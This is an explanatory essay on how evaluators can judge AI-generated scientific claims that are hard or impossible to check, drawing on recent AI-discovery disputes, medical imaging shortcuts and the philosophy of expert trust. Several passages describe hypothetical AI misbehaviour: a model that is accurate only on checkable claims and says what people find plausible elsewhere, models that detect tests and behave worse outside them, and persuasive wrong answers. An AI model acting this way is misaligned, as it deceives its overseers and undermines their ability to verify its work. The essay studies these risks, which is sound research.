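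Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding, and that he had shared drafts of his dissertation with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his claims that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using data from the same experiment that Anthropic's agents used. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

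Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's claim to novelty was limited. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and said Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and a partner gene.

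None of this is a reason to doubt that the system exists. If Mestre is right, two groups found the same pattern, which makes it more credible, though less so than if they had used different data. In the company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report that the repeats are highly active and appear as separate RNA units when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. We wouldn't expect that if the pattern were just an error in the database.

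Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but the researchers have not determined what it does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to change DNA with the system and show that the change doesn't happen when the enzyme is disabled.

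The argument over originality is hard to settle because nobody set up a blind test beforehand. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but they can't show whether Claude's training made it more likely to pick out this pattern. An independent audit of the training data would be better evidence on that question.

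### Testing the vaults

A later result from Anthropic involved more laboratory work. Vaults are hollow particles found by the thousand in animal cells, and biologists still don't know what they do. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (4 November 2026) announced the first three-dimensional structure of a vault from an organism that lacks the complex cells of animals and plants.

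With Claude's help, the team searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and chose 44 genes to test in *E. coli* bacteria. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that 15 of the genes produced protein the team could purify, and that the proteins from 7 of these formed vault-like particles. According to Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин*, cryo-electron microscopy confirmed the shape of four particles. The particle the team studied most closely, from a phage, had 96 copies of its protein, compared with 78 in a human vault.

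The team couldn't purify protein from the other 29 genes, so it learned almost nothing from them about whether Claude was right. Counting them as failures, for a success rate of 7 in 44, would be too harsh. Even a protein that failed to assemble in *E. coli* might assemble in its usual host.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, because earlier studies had suggested the same thing. He thought the real advance was the experiments showing that the particles form. Outside experts have not yet reviewed the preprint. Mestre complained again, saying he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such vaults assemble. Anthropic again denied that his work had influenced its own.

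### Is the model using the right signal?

A model can also answer hidden questions correctly for a reason unrelated to the claim. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from the same two places, the model rated a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On X-rays from Indiana, it did so 81.5% of the time.

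About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients. A rule based only on where an X-ray came from would have scored 0.861. Another model could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, partly by using the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers. Zech and colleagues then changed the training data to vary the difference in pneumonia rates. A larger difference raised the pneumonia model's score on X-rays from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana, as we would expect if the model was partly recognising hospitals.

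Other medical models looked just as suspicious at first, because they did things that experts can't. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google predicted people's recorded sex from photographs of the retina, with a score of 0.97. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that models could identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays. An evaluator who relied on what specialists can see would have dismissed both results. Gichoya and colleagues tested, one by one, whether likely artefacts explained their result.

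| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the hospital | Test it on X-rays from other hospitals | Scores across the X-ray tests were 0.91 to 0.99 |
| The model estimates body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Some diseases are more common in some groups | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 |
| One part of the image gives the answer away | Cover parts of the image, or show only those parts | No single region accounted for the result |
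| The model relies on visible anatomy | Filter the image until people can't recognise an X-ray | The model could still predict race |

These controls rule out several simple explanations but don't identify the signal. In 2024, William Lotter found that the way technicians take and process an X-ray, including its contrast and field of view, influences what such models predict about race. Part of the signal may therefore come from the imaging rather than the patient's body.

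For the retina, there is better evidence of a signal in the eye itself. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues tested a similar model on photographs from another hospital. The model identified sex correctly in 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision. If it were recognising the camera or the clinic, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to fall when the fovea was damaged.

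### Can people learn what the model has found?

In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to find out which features of the retina reveal sex. They looked at which parts of retinal photographs influenced a model's predictions of sex, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in a third. For example, male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at identifying sex from the photographs beforehand and did much better afterwards.

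Lisa Schut and colleagues did something similar with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (first released in 2023). They searched AlphaZero's activations for *concepts*, patterns that distinguish the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, and they discarded concepts already common in human games.

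Four grandmasters then took part in three stages:

1. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts.
2. They studied AlphaZero's choices in positions of the same kind.
3. They chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters scored higher in the third stage than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each had only about a dozen positions per stage, so the smallest gain was about one extra correct answer. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier positions.

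In this study, a correct answer was a move that AlphaZero preferred. The result shows that grandmasters can learn to choose as AlphaZero does, but our evidence that those choices are good is AlphaZero's record of winning games. We can confirm that the ophthalmologists improved without relying on a model's record, because the patients' recorded sex was known independently of the model.

### What should an evaluator spend time testing?

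All these tests take longer than making the claim. Co-Scientist needed two days to propose an answer that Penadés's group had taken most of a decade to establish. In the vault project, Claude suggested an additive that interfered with getting DNA into cells, and the researchers lost two weeks as a result. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. In slower fields, such as the treatment of chronic disease, untested claims will accumulate. According to Google DeepMind, the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

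Judging a model's explanation is faster than testing a prediction, but it provides weaker evidence because a fluent model can explain a false claim almost as well as a true one. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and the model could give a convincing explanation 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Reading a convincing explanation raises the probability only to about 10.5%. Now suppose the claim leads to a prediction that would come true 90% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Seeing the prediction come true raises the probability from 10% to 67%.

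The evidence from real systems also favours predictions over explanations. Kosmos was less accurate when it interpreted results than when it calculated them. Delavari's team had a model that could tell male from female eyes, but only 5 of the 14 differences they inferred from it passed both checks. A wrong explanation is therefore a poor reason to reject a correct prediction.

The prediction must be one that a rival explanation would get wrong. The pneumonia detector's results on new patients at the original hospitals could mean that it had learned to recognise diseased lungs or that it had learned to recognise hospitals. The X-rays from Indiana were a better test because recognising Mount Sinai didn't help there.

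## Does success on checkable claims justify trust in uncheckable ones?

Experiments are slow, so people will test only a small share of what models claim, and nobody knows how to test some claims. To judge an untested claim, an evaluator has to decide how much the model's successes on other questions should count. Patients make a similar judgement when they trust a surgeon, and philosophers have long argued about when such trust is reasonable.

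### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how someone who knows little about a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An evaluator can apply all five to a language model, but some work less well than they do for people.

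A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggests watching two experts debate instead. If one can answer every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a practised debater can give them without knowing the subject. Language models reply smoothly about almost anything, and Wen and colleagues showed that training can make their wrong answers more convincing.

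Agreement from a guru's followers adds no evidence if they believe whatever he believes. Goldman's condition is that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. The same condition applies to agreement from a second model.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that agreement can add evidence even without independence. For example, someone who compared several gurus before choosing one gives us a little evidence that this guru is reliable, even if she now repeats everything he says. This doesn't apply to two models that learned the same mistake from the same texts, because neither chose to follow the other.

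Credentials have a different weakness. Goldman notes that certifiers pass trainees who know what the certifiers regard as the basic facts of the field. A high benchmark score similarly shows that a model can give the accepted answers, which is only indirect evidence about whether a claim that contradicts those answers is true.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Only 5% of the studies paid for by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those paid for by nonprofit organisations. AI developers also profit from impressive results, and training can give a model a bias of its own. A model tuned on users' approval tends to agree with them. If it contradicts them, that bias can't explain the claim, so the claim is somewhat more credible. But if the developer rewarded the model for striking discoveries, the evaluator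 should be more suspicious of a striking claim.

### The eclipse and the track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. But to know whether an expert was right in the past, a novice would seem to need the knowledge that only experts have. Goldman answers that a claim can be hard to judge at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's forecasts keep coming true, people can conclude that her method is reliable even if they don't understand it. Luck is a poor explanation because she could have named so many wrong dates and places.

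The same reasoning applies to repairs. Someone who knows nothing about engines can see whether the car starts after the mechanic replaces a part.

We can trust a forecast of an eclipse in 2130 because astronomers use the same method for it as for past eclipses. A track record is a poorer guide when the new claim needs a different method or skill. Ramanujan was usually right but often wrong about primes, and de Branges succeeded with the Bieberbach conjecture but not with the Riemann Hypothesis. Similarly, a reader who had checked only Kosmos's calculations would have trusted its interpretations too much.

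A longer record doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose one model is right about 99% of all claims. Another is right about 99% of the claims people can check, but on the rest it says whatever they would find plausible. Both would build up the same record, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, whether the record covers a hundred claims or a million. The human simulator in the vault example is a model of the second kind, because it reports what people would believe instead of the model's latent knowledge.

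### What a spot check can show

Even when every claim can be checked, people may have time to check only some of them. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, and an evaluator checks 300 at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the claims were false, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

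| Errors found in 300 random claims | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | False claims this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 157 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 208 |

Even after a perfect result, about 100 claims could still be false, and the evaluator wouldn't know which ones. That may be acceptable for a reading list, but not for a list of drug doses.

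The calculation also requires every claim to have the same chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are too hard for anyone to check, so all 300 come from the other 9,000. The evaluator can conclude that no more than about 90 of those 9,000 are false, but has learned nothing directly about the hard ones. In the worst case, all 1,000 hard claims are also false, and the overall error rate is about 11%.

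If experts can check the hard claims, but only with great effort, a random sample of 300 from the whole set will give them about 30 hard claims to check. Finding no errors in those 30 only puts an upper bound of about 9.5% on the error rate among hard claims. To lower that bound to 1%, the experts would have to check about 300 hard claims without finding an error, so it makes sense to sample the hard claims separately and put most of the effort there.

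A model might also behave differently when someone is checking. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and reduced emissions only then. Language models can often recognise tests too. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. A model could use this ability to behave worse outside tests, though this result doesn't show that Gemini did.

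An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing which answers to check only after the model has answered every question. But a model may be able to tell from a question that nobody can check the answer, so the evaluator also needs questions that look uncheckable but aren't, such as the one José Penadés's group had already answered in unpublished experiments.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can study the step from checkable to uncheckable claims by pretending not to know some of the answers. They train a model with limited supervision, then use the hidden answers to see how well it does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label a set of questions and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result with

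performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on the correct answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student accuracy is 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the strong model has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two thirds of the gap.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. When GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks and recovered nearly 80% of the gap. This required changing the training to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

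These models are now old, and the experiment was easier than the real problem, partly because the strong models had already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks. The weak labels may only have prompted them to use what they had learned. No such text exists for questions beyond human knowledge. A strong model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because its training text is full of human ones.

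In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues tested how well models answer hard questions when their supervisor can correctly label only easy ones. Models trained only on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging, but people already knew the answers to the hard questions used in the study.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the student's accuracy and calibration depend heavily on the supervisor's, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy the supervisor's errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and their disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

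That would be useful because an evaluator can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But a student that made different mistakes from its supervisor would also disagree with it. To use the theorem on uncheckable claims, the evaluator would have to know that the theorem's assumptions hold for them.

In other experiments, performance fell as questions got harder. The decline was modest for probes trained on easy questions. It was much worse for Claude Haiku, whose approval of Claude Sonnet's answers was useful evidence on graduate-level science questions but not on Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator should therefore measure accuracy at several levels of difficulty, including the hardest that anyone can still check. A steep fall near that limit is a good reason to distrust the model beyond it. Steady accuracy is more encouraging, though it could still start to fall just past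 the limit.

### Should a better judge replace your own judgement?

Philosophers disagree about what an evaluator should do with their own opinion when a model's record justifies treating it as better than them at some kind of question. Linda Zagzebski argues for *preemption*, the view that an authority's belief should replace our own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. For example, we don't average a thermometer's reading with our own guess. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to Baril's review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*.

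The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the evaluator answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, the two will disagree on 340, and the model will be right on 270 of those. An evaluator who always follows the model gets 900 right, while one who overrides it in a random quarter of the disagreements gets 850.

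Zagzebski supports this with an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the rats' success doesn't require preemption. People would get the same answers if they kept all their own reasons and treated the authority's opinion as strong enough to outweigh them. She also argues that a better policy is to follow the authority except when we know it is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful. Suppose the evaluator in the example overrides the model only 20 times. If the evaluator is right in 18 of those cases, the score rises from 900 to 916, but if the evaluator is right in only 8, it falls to 896.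 An exception helps only if the evaluator is right more than half the time when using it.

Lackey's most serious objection concerns outrageous claims. Suppose someone treats her pastor as a moral authority, and he says that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no way to recognise that the claim is false. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make us stop regarding someone as an authority, as when a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey points out that to notice this, the patient has to weigh the doctor's advice against what she already knows, which preemption is supposed to rule out.

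I find Lackey's argument against replacement persuasive, but her exception for doubtful claims is risky when an unwelcome claim is true. Linus Pauling would have used it against quasicrystals, and many doctors would have used it against Semmelweis. Before relying on the exception, evaluators should check how often they were right in the past when they felt this sure that a better-informed source was wrong.

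Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whom we can judge partly by how well they explain things and respond to our concerns. She says that even when we can't tell which expert is right, we can often tell which one clarifies the subject better. This test is less helpful with language models, because developers can train them to explain things and respond to concerns well whether or not their conclusions are true.

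Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the weighing view to AI. He says users should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

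Otherwise, they should defer. An uncheckable claim will often fall under the first condition, because nobody can validate a system directly on claims of that kind. Zagzebski's view has a similar limit, since an authority has that status only in some domain. Neither view gives a way to determine how far a domain extends beyond the cases people have checked.

### Trusting a system that nobody understands

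*Reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge that Goldman helped develop, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek used this idea to defend trust in computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow. They proposed judging a simulation by whether people have tested its code and results, whether its output stays stable when the inputs change slightly, how it has performed before, and what experts know about it.

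Aspirin is a good precedent. Doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and trials could show that it worked even though no one knew how. By the same reasoning, a hospital could trust an opaque model that had repeatedly predicted which patients would get worse.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even a highly accurate AI system can't have genuine expertise, and rejects the idea that the system's accuracy obliges people to rely on it. That may be right about the word "expertise", but we can have good reason to trust something that isn't an expert, such as a thermometer.

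A bigger difficulty with uncheckable claims is deciding which process to assess. Suppose a model is right on 97% of medical questions, 85% of questions about drug interactions and 60% of questions about drugs approved in the past year. If it describes an interaction between two new drugs, all three figures apply. The narrowest category seems the most relevant, but it may contain only a handful of checked cases. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. A reliabilist has to choose a category before they can justify trust in an opaque system. If a claim is unlike any that people have checked, they can't tell from the record which category to choose.

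### Claims that no later event will settle

We can check an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse by waiting for the predicted date. But if a model concludes that it is wrong to eat animals, and an evaluator who knows the same facts about farming disagrees, no later observation will show which of them was right.

In Pierson and Gibert's interview *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher imagines a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife says so. This seems odd, although it would be normal for him to trust her sense of direction. McGrath thinks moral questions have correct answers and that deferring to others about them can, in principle, give us knowledge. But it is hard to find someone to defer to, because we recognise experts most easily with what she calls an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", and she argues that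 ethics has none.

People have suggested several substitutes, and each has a weakness.

One approach to moral disagreement is to look for ordinary mistakes. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, argues that we can sometimes show that one side relies on false beliefs or is biased by its interests. McGrath concedes that opponents of slavery had good reason to think money was distorting its defenders' judgement. A model could help by checking both sides' factual claims and pointing out contradictions. But many moral disagreements may remain after both sides have corrected their facts, and an error in one side's argument doesn't prove the other side right.

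Another test is whether people or models converge on the same answer. McGrath notes that philosophers have not reached agreement despite long study. Counting opinions is also problematic. Sherman thinks human cloning is probably not inherently wrong, but if everyone's moral judgement deserved equal weight, a large enough majority against it would oblige him to become confident that it is wrong. Models might agree only because they learned from the same texts.

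We could also look for the qualities that a moral expert should have, but we would be using a disputed moral theory to choose the expert. Cholbi argues that the conditions for moral expertise depend on which moral theory is true. Someone who thinks only consequences matter would look for an adviser who predicts them well, while someone who thinks promises bind us whatever the consequences might distrust that adviser.

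Developers could train a model only on texts written before most people condemned slavery and test whether its answers condemned slavery anyway. Success would be impressive, but the test assumes that we are right about slavery, which is reasonable, and it can include only questions on which we are confident that we know better than people did then. It would favour a model whose answers anticipate our opinions, and wouldn't show whether a model's claim that we are making a moral mistake is correct.

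AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have a similar problem. They hope AI models will do much of this research, so people will have to judge work they may not fully understand. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay from April 2025, Joe Carlsmith argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than other work in the field. He is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls the rest *conceptual* alignment research. An example would be deciding what evidence could show that a future system is safe to deploy.

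Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable work first and using the results to help automate the conceptual work safely. He thinks this has a real chance of success but also finds failure plausible. A commenter on the essay objected that he underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If so, researchers can't neatly finish the checkable work before starting the conceptual work. Carlsmith answers that scientists can correct their concepts by comparing them with experimental results.

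Experiments may help less with alignment. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in ordinary conversations, and then judge how well that predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high, a judgement that nobody can directly check.

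Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues worry about systematic errors in areas where human judgement is also flawed. A second reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing some of the errors if they were independent, but a human reviewer could easily make the same systematic mistake as the model.
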